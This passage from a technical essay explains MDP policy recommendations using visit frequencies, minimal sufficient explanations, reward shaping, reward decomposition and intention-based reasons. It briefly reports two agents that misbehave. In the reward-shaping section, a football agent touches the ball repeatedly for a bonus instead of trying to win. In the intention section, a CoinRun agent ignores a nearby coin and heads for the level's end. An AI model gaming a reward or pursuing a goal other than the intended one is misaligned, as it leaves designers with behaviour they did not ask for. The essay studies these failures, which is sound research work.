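Here $\lambda^*_s(s')$ is the frequency of $s'$ under the recommended policy when the process starts in $s$. For a day of neglect, this gives $1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \times \tfrac{4}{3} = \tfrac{7}{6}$ visits to "working", as before. The correction can matter in handwashing, where the process may be in the same state at many steps.

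## What visit frequencies prove about the chosen action, and what they leave open

Whether the best action must reach the best states most often depends on how many different rewards the model contains. A student who reads that two courses lead to a completed degree as often as any other choice could easily conclude that the program recommends whatever reaches the best outcomes most often. When they introduce their templates, Khan and colleagues similarly suggest that one reason for choosing an action could be that it has the highest frequency of reaching a scenario, especially one with a high reward. They also warn that a worse action can have the highest frequency for such a scenario.

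### Rewards with two values

Suppose that every state earns either a high reward $r_{high}$ or a low reward $r_{low}$, and that the frequencies add up to the same total $H$ under every action. An action that leads to highly rewarded states $\lambda$ times leads to the others $H - \lambda$ times, so its value is

$$\lambda\, r_{high} + (H - \lambda)\, r_{low} = H r_{low} + \lambda\, (r_{high} - r_{low})$$

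Only $\lambda$ differs between actions, and it is multiplied by a positive factor, so ranking the actions by value gives the same order as ranking them by how often they reach highly rewarded states. In the workshop, maintaining the machine today leads to 4/3 working days and neglecting it leads to 7/6. This comparison alone proves that maintaining is better, and the owner doesn't need to know that a working day earns 3. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) proves a closely related result. If the only rewards are 0 and some number $r$, replacing $r$ with any other number of the same sign leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

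The proof needs the equal totals. Suppose that runs can end early and that the two rewards are 2 and 1. "Quit" ends the run after one visit to a state worth 2, while "stay" leads to three visits to states worth 1. Without discounting, staying is worth 3 and quitting is worth 2, although staying never reaches the better state. (If the low reward is 0, the term $H r_{low}$ vanishes and the totals no longer matter.)

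The proof also doesn't cover course advising as a whole, because that problem has two reward variables with two values each, so the total reward can be 0, 100 or 200. This is how pair B in the previous section could lead to three areas more often than pair A and still be the worse choice.

### Rewards with more than two values

With three reward values, the claim can fail completely. Suppose one action always earns 6, and another earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The safe action has the higher expected reward, 6 versus 5, but it never reaches the best state, while the risky action reaches it half the time.

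Weng gives an example in which the frequencies stay fixed and the best action changes. In state 1, action $a$ earns a small reward and keeps the process in state 1. Action $b$ earns a big reward, but half the time it leads to state 2, where the process earns nothing for one step before returning to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5. Solving the occupancy equation for the two policies gives the visits in the table.

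| Action always taken in state 1 | Visits with big reward | Visits with small reward | Visits with no reward | Value if rewards are 2, 1, 0 | Value if rewards are 10, 9, 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| $b$ | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 16 |

The outcomes have the same order under both sets of rewards. But $b$ is better under one set, and under the other the best policy never earns the big reward. So a user who knows every frequency and the order of the outcomes may still be unable to tell which action is best.

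### What always holds

A weaker statement is true for any number of reward values. Sort the values from lowest to highest, $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_n$, and let $C_k$ be the discounted number of visits to states that earn at least $r_k$. Each visit earns $r_1$, plus the increment from $r_1$ to $r_2$ if the state earns at least $r_2$, and so on up to the state's own reward. Adding this up over all visits gives

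$$V = H r_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} (r_k - r_{k-1})\, C_k$$

Now subtract the same expression for a worse action, whose counts are $C'_k$. The term $H r_1$ cancels:

$$V^* - Q(s_0, a') = \sum_{k=2}^{n} (r_k - r_{k-1})\, (C^*_k - C'_k)$$

The left side and every increment are positive, so at least one of the differences $C^*_k - C'_k$ must be positive. So for any worse action, there is at least one reward threshold such that the best action leads to more discounted time at or above it. For the safe action, the threshold is 6, because it yields at least 6 every time and the risky action does so half the time. In Weng's example with rewards 10, 9 and 0, the threshold is 9, where $a$ has 2 visits and $b$ has 1.6.

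The threshold may be different for each rival, which limits how much use the templates can make of this result. Here is a one-step choice between three actions:

| Action | Reward 0 | Reward 5 | Reward 10 | At least 5 | At least 10 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Y | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6 |

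X is the best action. It beats Y at the threshold of 10 and Z at the threshold of 5, but its frequency is between theirs in every column. Its minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) needs two statements because the gains are 5 and 1.5 and the total must exceed 6. X has neither the highest nor the lowest frequency for either reward, so both statements use Template 3, which makes no comparison. The user reads only that X leads to a reward of 10 about 0.5 times and to a reward of 5 about 0.3 times.

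Weng reduces the comparison to one number per policy by treating the increments as a bag of reference rewards. For rewards of 10, 9 and 0, the bag holds one ticket marked "big" and nine marked "small". Suppose we pick one of a policy's visits at random, in proportion to its discounted weight, and draw a ticket. Under $a$, every visit earns the small reward, which is at least as good as the ticket 90% of the time. Under $b$, the visit's reward is at least as good as the ticket 80% of the time. These percentages are in the same proportion as the policies' values, 18 and 16. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the bag holds one ticket of each kind, and the percentages are 50% for $a$ and 80% for $b$. A user may find "at least as good as the standard 90% of the time" easier to understand than a value of 18, but she would have to accept the bag as a reasonable standard.

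### Dominance at every threshold

Sometimes the best action is at least as good as another at every threshold. If we divide the frequencies by $H$ to get a probability distribution over rewards, this condition is first-order stochastic dominance. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) defines one distribution as dominating another if, for every number $x$, it has at least as high a probability of exceeding $x$.

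Dominance proves more than optimality. An action that dominates is at least as good under any rewards that keep the same order, because the increments are always positive. If an action falls short at even one threshold, it is worse under some rewards in the same order, such as those with a very large increment at that threshold and very small ones elsewhere. Two reward values leave only one threshold to compare, so one of any two actions always dominates. With three or more values, many pairs of actions have no such relation, and Weng remarks that dominance generally doesn't discriminate very well between policies.

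Dominance holds in the example of the workshop with a service contract. A day earns 4 if the machine works and the contract is in force, 3 if only the machine works, 1 if only the contract is in force, and 0 if neither is true.

| Day earns at least | Visits, maintain today | Visits, neglect today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Maintaining the machine is ahead in all three rows, so it would still be better if the owner had misjudged what the machine and the contract are worth, as long as she had the order right. The MSE for the same choice has two statements and depends on the exact rewards. (The comparison holds for a fixed plan after today. If new rewards change what the owner should do later, she has to recompute the frequencies.)

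### Whether a reader can check the proof

An MSE should prove that the recommended action is best. In the example from Poupart and colleagues, with values of 162 and 93, the MSE is a single statement that the recommended courses lead to covering three areas about 0.95 times, as often as any other choice. To turn this into a proof, the student would need three facts that the program uses but doesn't print: covering the areas is worth 100, the lowest rewards are 0, and every other pair of courses is worth less than 95.

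If the program also printed the runner-up's frequency for the areas, 0.68, a student who knew the rewards could work out that the areas contribute 95 points to the recommended action and 68 to the runner-up. Khan and colleagues offer roughly this to users who ask about an action they prefer, by filling in the same statements for that action. But the student still would not know how often the runner-up leads to six courses. If that frequency were 1, the runner-up would be worth 168, which is more than the full value of the recommended action. The proof requires the frequency to be below 0.27, and it is 0.25. The proof also requires a similar check for each of the other 19 pairs.

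With different numbers, she could check the comparison with the runner-up without knowing any rewards. The recommended pair leads to six courses 0.67 times, compared with 0.25 for the runner-up, and to three areas 0.95 times, compared with 0.68. It meets both requirements more often, so it is better however much each is worth. This comparison takes two statements with two figures each, while the MSE has one statement with one figure.

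In general, a reader who sees only some of the reward variables has to assume the worst about the rest, which means the lowest reward for the recommended action and the highest for its rival. If each variable $R$ has two values that differ by $\Delta_R$, and the frequencies under the two actions of the higher value are $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda'_R$, the statements prove the point to her only if

$$\sum_{R\ \text{shown}} (\lambda_R - \lambda'_R)\, \Delta_R > \sum_{R\ \text{omitted}} H \Delta_R$$

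In the course example, $H$ is 1. The areas alone give 27 on the left and 100 on the right, and the courses alone give 42 and 100, so neither is enough. The smallest explanation that satisfies the program is therefore different from the smallest one that a reader can check.

When an explanation has only one statement, a student who knows the program's rule can still read "as often as any other" as "more often than any other", because no other action can match the recommended one on every statement of a sufficient explanation. This inference assumes that the program applied the rule correctly.

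Khan and colleagues recommend sufficiency for designers, who want to debug the model, and minimality for users, who want to read as little as necessary. This division makes sense because a designer can look up the values that the explanation leaves out, so the MSE can work as a proof for her. For a student, it is closer to a report that the program has found a proof. Even the full set of numbers would prove only that the action is best in the model, since the method cannot justify the model's probabilities and rewards, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

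### Meeting both requirements at once

In the course example, the recommended pair gives a student a 67% chance of completing six courses and a 95% chance of covering three areas. She needs both to graduate, and given only these figures, her chance of doing both could be anywhere from 62% to 67%. It can't be higher than her chance of completing six courses, and it can't be lower than 62% because her chance of missing at least one requirement is at most 33% + 5% = 38%.

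This range is narrow because 0.95 is close to 1. For pair A, with frequencies of 0.9 and 0.5, the chance of meeting both requirements is between 0.4 and 0.5. For pair B, with 0.6 and 0.7, it is between 0.3 and 0.6. So B may be the better choice for a student who needs both, even though A has the higher value. The model assigns a reward of 100 to each requirement separately, so A's value is 140 however often both are met together. With more requirements, the range can become too wide to be useful. If there are ten, and the student has a 90% chance of meeting each, her chance of meeting them all could be anything from 0 to 0.9.

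The 2008 program reported a 73.51% chance of meeting both requirements. Grouping the contributions by reward variable loses this joint probability. A designer could add a scenario for "both requirements met", but if it had no reward of its own, its gain would be 0 and the MSE would never have to include it. Giving it a reward would change the model and possibly the recommendation. The simplest solution is probably to print the joint probability next to the MSE.

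The same limits apply to repeated visits, with $H$ in place of 1. Under constant maintenance, the workshop has 4/3 days with a working machine and 5/3 days with a contract, out of 2 days, so the number of days with both must be between 1 and 4/3. The table of thresholds gives the actual number, 1.25, but the owner can't work it out from the two statements in her MSE.

### Equal frequencies and different risks

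Suppose the workshop owner rents a second machine for two days, and there is no discounting. One supplier's machine is certain to work on exactly one of the two days. The other supplier's machine will work on both days or on neither, with equal probability. The expected number of working days is 1 for both machines, so with a reward of 3 per working day, the value is 3. An explanation based on frequencies would therefore be the same for both suppliers. But if the owner has promised a customer one finished order by the end of the second day, she is certain to be able to deliver with the first supplier's machine and has a 50% chance of failing with the second's.

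Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, argue that if two policies have the same expected performance, we would prefer the one with less variation. They show that frequencies can express some limits on risk, namely limits on how far rewards fall short of each reward level on average over time. Every such average is a dot product of the frequencies with some function of the reward, so the limits fit into a linear program like the one for finding the best frequencies. These limits can distinguish a sure 6 from a gamble on 10 or 0, because the two actions have different frequencies at each reward level. They can't distinguish the two suppliers, who both provide one day at 3 and one day at 0 on average but differ in how the good days are grouped within a run.

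A complete list of frequencies, one for every state-action pair, would contain more information, because it determines the policy, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) notes. Anyone with this list and the transition probabilities could therefore compute the policy's risks. For the rented machines, a complete state description would have to include the machine's supplier and whether it has worked so far. But users see grouped frequencies, and grouping those states into "working" and "broken" removes the difference.

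In *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation*, Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues (2024) keep the information that averaging removes. In their example, a policy goes to the fork of a T-shaped maze, then turns right with probability 1/2, left with probability 1/3 or back with probability 1/6. Each route has its own pattern of visits. The ordinary visit frequencies are the average of the three patterns, weighted by these probabilities, and no single run looks like that average. Their method learns the patterns together with their probabilities. Applying a reward function to each pattern then gives the whole distribution of total reward, including the chance of a bad result, with no further learning. The reward in each state has to be fixed, because random rewards could depend on the route. An explanation built on these patterns could show the owner that the machine will work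 on both days or on neither.

Some goals depend on visit frequencies in a way that no set of rewards can express. Milosevic and Scherf discuss goals such as visiting a diverse range of states, where the value is a nonlinear function of the frequencies. The value is then no longer a sum of each frequency times a fixed reward, so an explanation cannot break it into separate contributions.

### Reward shaping

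So far the rewards have been fixed, so an explanation could at least identify the states with high rewards. But very different rewards can produce the same optimal policy, and the policy itself may give no reason to prefer one set of rewards over another.

Designers often change rewards to make learning easier. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it finds anything to learn from, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. But in an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

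Potential-based reward shaping avoids this problem. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which typically measures how promising the state is. Each move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes the set of optimal policies. The reason is that the extra rewards cancel. Over a run that visits $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, their discounted sum is

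$$\left[\gamma \Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma \left[\gamma \Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \gamma^2 \left[\gamma \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\right] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, except that of the starting state, which is only subtracted. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in $s_0$ by $\Phi(s_0)$, so the gaps between the actions stay the same. If runs can end, the last potential is not cancelled. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that all states in which a run ends must therefore have a potential of 0.

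The most helpful potential for a learning agent is the optimal value function itself. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend potentials close to it, since they draw the agent's exploration towards good states early on. In the workshop this means a potential of 4 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. The expected rewards become:

- maintaining a working machine: $3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 4 - 4 = 0$
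- neglecting a working machine: $3 + 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 4 - 4 = -0.5$
- a broken machine: $0 + 0.5 \times 0 - 0 = 0$

Maintaining is still better by 0.5. But every reward under the optimal policy is now 0, and a working machine earns no more than a broken one. There are no highly rewarded states left to count. The same thing happens in any model, because the shaped reward of an action equals its action value minus the value of the state. That is 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one. (For individual nights, the shaped reward is 1 if a working machine survives and $-1$ if it breaks. These average out to 0 under maintenance.)

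The algorithm would still produce an MSE. The lowest reward is $-0.5$, and maintaining leads to a reward of 0 about 2 times, compared with 1 time for neglecting the machine today. One statement, based on Template 1, is sufficient: maintaining is the only action likely to lead to a reward of 0 about 2 times, more often than any other. The scenario in this statement is that the machine is either maintained or broken. The explanation passes every test in the algorithm, but the owner learns only that if she follows the best policy, she'll never depart from it.

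Other potentials can produce an explanation that points to the wrong state. Suppose a broken machine has a potential of $-8$ and a working one has 0. The owner then pays a fine of 4 on the night the machine breaks and receives 4 on every day it stands broken. With a discount factor of 0.5, those later payments are worth 4 on the night of the fine, so they cancel it. The expected reward is now 1 for maintaining a working machine, 0 for neglecting it and 4 for a broken machine. Maintaining and neglecting a working machine still have values of 4 and 3.5, as in the original model. But 2.67 of the 4 points for maintaining it come from days when the machine is broken, so the MSE lists a statement about the broken machine first, as the largest contribution in favour of maintenance.

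The proof that rescaling the rewards leaves the MSE unchanged doesn't extend to shaping. Shaping changes how important each state is in the explanation, but it doesn't change the visits or the gaps in value between actions. A designer who sees a new MSE after shaping the rewards therefore can't conclude that the policy has changed, or that any action has become more or less attractive compared with another.

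### Choosing among equivalent rewards

If many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, a designer can look for the one that is easiest to explain. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this to inspect rewards that a program has learned from people. They search for the potential whose shaped reward scores lowest on a measure of complexity. One of their measures favours sparse rewards, which are close to 0 on most moves, and another favours smooth rewards, which change little from one step to the next. They don't claim that either measure captures everything that makes a reward easy to understand, and they suggest showing the user several versions.

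The workshop shows how much this can help. Overnight, a working machine can survive or break, or a broken machine can stay broken. Originally these outcomes earn 3, 3 and 0. If each is counted once, the potential that minimizes the sum of the absolute rewards is 3 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. The owner then earns 1.5 each time the machine survives the night and nothing otherwise. Surviving nights have a frequency of 2/3 if she maintains the machine today, twice the 1/3 if she neglects it, which is enough for Template 1. With the original rewards, the explanation told her that maintenance leads to a working machine about 1.33 times, as often as any other action. Now it tells her that maintenance is the only action likely to get the machine through the night about 0.67 times, more often than any other. The new statement is clearer because it no longer counts today, when the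 machine works whatever she does.

Jenner and Gleave tested their method on a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. They disguised this reward with several potentials, including random ones, and the method recovered a reward close to the original each time. It also recovered a less sparse reward for following a diagonal path. These are favourable cases, because they knew that a simple equivalent existed.

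Rewards learned from comparisons between behaviours stayed noisy, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Rewards learned from demonstrations were further from the true ones, and no potential could remove the difference. In a task where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the method made the learned rewards considerably simpler but left some noise. Because the method had cleanly removed shaping from the true reward, Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards. They judged all of this from plots and did not test whether users understood the simplified rewards better.

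Later work also uses simplicity to choose among rewards. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that infinitely many rewards could have produced an expert's policy. When rewards may vary over time, it selects the reward function that changes the fewest times, or one that combines a common set of features with changing weights.

Other work tries to keep rewards meaningful during shaping. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) points out that the intermediate rewards from automatic shaping have no interpretable meaning, and instead shapes rewards with numerical features of the task. According to *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), rewarding only a few important states by hand gives a reward that people can read, but often changes the optimal policy. Shaping by the optimal value function preserves the optimal policy, but spreads rewards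 over many states, which makes them harder to interpret.

If the designer still has the original rewards, a simpler solution is to train the agent on the shaped rewards and compute the contributions for explanations from the original ones, since both have the same optimal policies. If the agent stores a separate value for each state, she may not need to shape the rewards at all. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2003 proof that shaping is then equivalent to using the potentials as the agent's initial guesses at the state values. This gives the agent the same head start without changing the rewards, so a working machine still earns 3.

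## Explaining why one action was chosen over another

A user who already has another action in mind needs a contrastive explanation, meaning a reason for choosing the recommended action over that one. This reason depends on where the two actions differ, so a reward that contributes a lot to the recommended action explains little of the choice if it contributes almost as much to the other.

To see this, subtract the value of the other action $a'$ from the value of the recommended one. Both values are dot products with the same rewards, so

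$$V^* - Q(s_0, a') = \sum_i (\lambda_i - \lambda'_i)\, r_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda'_i$ are the frequencies of scenario $i$ under the two actions. The scenario contributes $\lambda_i r_i$ to the recommended action, but only $(\lambda_i - \lambda'_i)\, r_i$ to the gap.

In the course example from Poupart and colleagues, the recommended pair has a value of 162 and the runner-up has a value of 93. Covering three areas contributes the most to the recommended pair's value, so the minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) mentions only the areas. But the areas account for only 27 points of the 69-point difference, and the courses account for the other 42.

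Suppose the degree also includes a compulsory seminar worth 200, which every student completes whichever electives she picks. The values become 362 and 293, and the gap is still 69. The MSE now has two statements, one about the seminar and one about the areas, because their terms add up to 295, which is more than 293. The first statement is about a reward that doesn't affect the choice, and the MSE still leaves out the courses, which account for most of the gap.

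### Filling the same templates for the student's own choice

Students who tried the course-advising program often asked why one pair of courses was better than another, especially if they preferred a pair it hadn't recommended. Khan and colleagues extended the program to answer them. It first presents the MSE for the recommended action, then fills in the templates for the same scenarios with the frequencies for the student's preferred action. A student who prefers the runner-up would read that the recommended pair leads to three areas about 0.95 times and the runner-up about 0.68 times. This takes almost no extra computation because the program already has the frequencies for every action.

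The comparison is more informative than the MSE alone. For instance, the student would see a frequency of 1 for the compulsory seminar under both pairs and could disregard it. But the program picks the scenarios before she names her pair, using only the recommended action's gains and the runner-up's value. It therefore compares the same scenarios whichever pair she asks about, and in this example she never learns that her pair is much less likely to get her to six courses.

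The first statement can favour her own choice. Suppose the recommended pair leads to six courses 0.8 times and to three areas 0.6 times on average, while hers leads to six courses 0.9 times and to three areas 0.3 times. If each requirement is worth 100, the recommended pair has a value of 140 and hers has a value of 120. The MSE needs both statements, and it puts the courses first because they contribute 80 of the 140, against 60 for the areas. So when she asks why her pair wasn't recommended, the first statement shows that her pair does better on courses. The second statement gives the reason, which is that the recommended pair leads to three areas more often.

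### Separate action values for each reward

The obvious remedy is to select reasons by how much they differ between the two actions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues did this in 2019 for agents that learn by trial and error, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They give each reward type $c$, which corresponds to a reward variable, its own action value $Q_c(s, a)$. This value counts only rewards of that type, and the values for all types add up to the ordinary action value. For a planned policy, $Q_c$ is the sum of the contributions from one reward variable, so anyone who has the frequencies can compute it.

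To compare actions $a_1$ and $a_2$, they subtract the values type by type:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ is an advantage of $a_1$ and a negative one is a disadvantage. They display these differences as a bar chart, with one bar per reward type. (An agent that keeps a belief map, a table of expected future visits, allows the same subtraction state by state.)

A chart with many bars can be overwhelming, so they also define a short version, which they too call a minimal sufficient explanation but abbreviate to MSX. Let $d$ be the total size of all the disadvantages. The first part of the MSX is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them:

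$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_M |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

The second part shows why the user needs every advantage in that set. Let $v$ be the sum of the advantages in $\text{MSX}^+$ without the smallest one. The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs $v$:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_M |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} (-\Delta_c) > v$$

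Taking the largest items first finds both sets, for the same reason as with the MSE.

In the example with values of 162 and 93, the differences are 42 for courses and 27 for areas, and $d$ is 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are empty when all the differences are positive, meaning that the chosen action is better in every respect. Their formula gives a slightly different result, because an empty set sums to 0, which is not greater than $d$. Read strictly, it would require one advantage, the largest, which is courses. The explanation does not consist of areas alone on either reading.

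Pair A has a real disadvantage in the earlier choice, where it earns 90 points from courses and 50 from areas, while pair B earns 60 and 70. The differences are +30 for courses and −20 for areas. Since 30 is more than 20, $\text{MSX}^+$ contains only courses, and $\text{MSX}^-$ contains only areas. The student learns that A is better because its advantage on courses outweighs its disadvantage on areas. The MSE for the same choice also has two statements, but neither presents areas as a disadvantage of A.

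The MSX leaves things out only when there are more reward types. Suppose a richer model of course advising gives these differences between two pairs:

| Reward type | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Six courses | +30 |
| Three areas | +18 |
| Early graduation | +5 |
| High grades | −25 |
| Match with interests | −12 |
| Free Fridays | −2 |

The disadvantages add up to 39. Courses alone come to 30, which is not enough to outweigh them, but courses and areas together come to 48. Grades and interests come to 37, which is enough to outweigh courses without areas. So the MSX contains these four types and omits the other two. A student who sees only these four has to trust the program that the omitted disadvantages come to less than 11, the difference between 48 and 37. If she saw all six bars, she could check the whole comparison herself.

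Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the MSE as stricter and say that it produces larger explanations, because it counts everything it omits at the lowest possible reward. This is true of advantages. Suppose the lowest rewards are 0 and an MSE mentions the reward types in a set $E$. The recommended action then earns more from $E$ alone than its rival earns from all types. Its net advantage on $E$ is therefore greater than everything the rival earns elsewhere, and so outweighs any disadvantage elsewhere. This means the advantages in $E$ are enough for $\text{MSX}^+$, which can't contain more types than the MSE. But the full MSX can be larger. If one action earns 100 from courses and nothing from areas, and the other earns nothing from courses and 30 from areas, the MSE has one statement while the MSX has an advantage and a disadvantage. An MSX also covers only one rival, whereas a single MSE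 covers all of them.

Differences avoid some of the problems that contributions have when the rewards change. Adding a constant to one reward variable adds the same amount to both actions if their total frequencies are equal, so the difference stays the same. An impossible reward of $-1000$ for expulsion, which lengthened the MSE, has no effect because neither action can lead to it. Potential-based shaping also cancels, so the shaped rewards that put the broken machine first in the workshop's MSE don't change the difference between maintenance and neglect.

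### Learning the separate values correctly

The separate values explain the agent's choices only if they all describe the same future behaviour. An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), trains each one as if the agent would later act for that reward type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the action $a^+$ with the highest total value in the next state $s'$, and move every $Q_c(s, a)$ towards

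$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a^+)$$

When an agent stores the $Q_c$ values in a table, each $Q_c$ provably converges to the correct value for the optimal policy under the usual conditions for this kind of learning.

In one example, an HRA agent moves around a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure. When it stands directly below the treasure, it should go up, but it walks into a wall until time runs out. The separate values for gold and treasure show why. HRA predicts about the same treasure for every action, but extra gold for any action that doesn't end the run. It adds together rewards that the agent could collect only by following different plans.

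In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely, they trained an agent with their own method. The agent's action values depended almost entirely on shaping rewards. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should matter most, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the rewards for low speed and for being close to the pad. If these rewards had been strictly potential-based, their bars would have been 0. So either the shaping could change which policy is best or the learned values were inaccurate, and a designer would want to know about either problem. These two case studies show how experts can use the bars. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the bars with non-experts in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*.

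### When a rewarded outcome is a reason

A difference shows how much a reward favours one action, but not which outcomes the agent chose the action to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for this, based on philosophical work on intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

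Two complications make the full definition longer. An agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough alone, like a donor who gives to charity only because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her taxes. An outcome may also depend on chance, so that it would sometimes have happened whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues therefore treat the agent's decision as the choice of a policy $\pi$ and call one complete result of all the chance events a setting. They take a set of outcome variables $Y$ and a set of settings $W$ for each variable. Under an alternative policy $\hat\pi$, they fix each variable, in its chosen settings only, to the value it would have had under $\pi$. The agent intends these outcomes if

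$$E_\pi[U] \le E_{\hat\pi}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed in } W]$$

where $U$ is the total utility, and if no smaller choice of variables or settings would satisfy the inequality.

Suppose that the workshop's machine survives a quarter of nights whatever the owner does, survives another quarter only if she has maintained it, and breaks on the remaining half regardless. Maintaining it today is worth 4 and neglecting it is worth 3.5. If the machine were guaranteed to survive neglect on the second kind of night too, the value of neglect would rise by $0.25 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 0.5$ to 4, making the two actions equal. So the owner intends to have a working machine tomorrow only on the nights when maintenance saves it. The 1.33 working days in her MSE also include today, when the machine works anyway, and days after nights it would have survived without her help.

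The transition probabilities alone don't determine this result. The machine survives the night with probability 0.5 if maintained and 0.25 if neglected, but it might not survive maintenance on every night that it would survive neglect. If the two chances were independent, then on one night in eight it would survive neglect but not maintenance. Ward and colleagues therefore need a structural model, which fixes the outcome for every combination of action and setting. Occupancy frequencies don't require such a model.

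In the course example, the same test gives a different answer from both the MSE and the MSX. If the runner-up guaranteed six courses as often as the chosen action does, its value would rise from 93 to 135. Doing the same for the areas would raise it to 120. Only both together would bring it to 162, so the student, like the donor, intends both outcomes.

| Choice | Rewards in the MSE | Advantages in the MSX | Intended outcomes |
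| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended pair (162) over runner-up (93) | Areas | None, or courses by the strict formula | Courses and areas |
| Pair A (140) over pair B (130) | Courses and areas | Courses | Courses |
| Maintenance over neglect, with a service contract | Working machine and contract | None, or working machine by the strict formula | Working machine |

(For the last column, suppose that whichever action reaches a scenario more often also reaches it in every setting in which the other does.)

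Both actions reach the service contract, a rewarded state, equally often. It appears in the owner's MSE with a frequency of 1.67, although guaranteeing it under neglect would add nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that if an outcome is the same under every policy in some setting, the agent does not intend it there. By this test, a high frequency and a high reward aren't enough to make a state a reason for an action.

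The result depends on which alternatives are considered. Completing the compulsory seminar is not a reason to choose one pair of electives over another. But if the student could also drop out, and dropping out were worth nothing, guaranteeing only the courses and areas would not make dropping out as good as staying. The guarantee would have to include the seminar too, so completing it is one of the student's reasons for staying.

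Intention also covers steps on the way to a reward. In Ward and colleagues' example, a coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if it already had them. If having the beans earns no reward of its own, that scenario has a gain of 0 and the MSE never has to include it. Similarly, a student may take a course mainly because it is a prerequisite for another, and an explanation that includes only rewarded scenarios would miss that reason.

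To study agents whose goals are unknown, Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome and observing whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one agent was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination of outcomes this way is infeasible. A designer with the full MDP can guarantee one outcome at a time and solve the model again.

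### Changing the model to find causes

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of "what if" question to every part of an MDP. Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and notes that explanations based on which inputs would have to change are still under-represented.

Their framework represents the policy's computation as a structural causal model, a set of variables linked by equations. The rewards, transition probabilities, state values and chosen actions are variables, and Bellman's equation supplies most of the links. A second, simpler model keeps the policy fixed and treats the variables of the current state as possible causes.

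A set of variables $X$ is a weak cause of an action if two conditions hold. First, some change to $X$, possibly together with changes to a set of other variables $W$, leads to a different action. Second, as long as $X$ keeps its actual values, the changes to $W$ don't alter the action. If no smaller part of $X$ is also a weak cause, $X$ is an actual cause. Its responsibility is $1/(1+|W|)$, so it is 1 when $W$ is empty and 1/2 when $W$ contains one variable.

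Nashed and colleagues developed an algorithm called MeanRESP to rank causes more finely. It tries different values for $X$, first with $W$ empty and then with larger sets. The score is the average share of these values that change the action, divided by $1+|W|$.

In one test case, a robot at a junction goes left, where two possible goals are worth 80 each. Going right leads to a goal worth 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to one worth 70. MeanRESP finds a single cause among the transition probabilities, the chance of reaching the better goal on the right, with a score of 0.66. If that chance is $p$, going right is worth $70 + 30p$, ignoring the small cost of moving. This exceeds 80 when $p$ is above one third, so about two thirds of the possible values of $p$ would change the robot's choice, which roughly explains the score. The probabilities on the left are not a cause because both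 goals there are worth the same.

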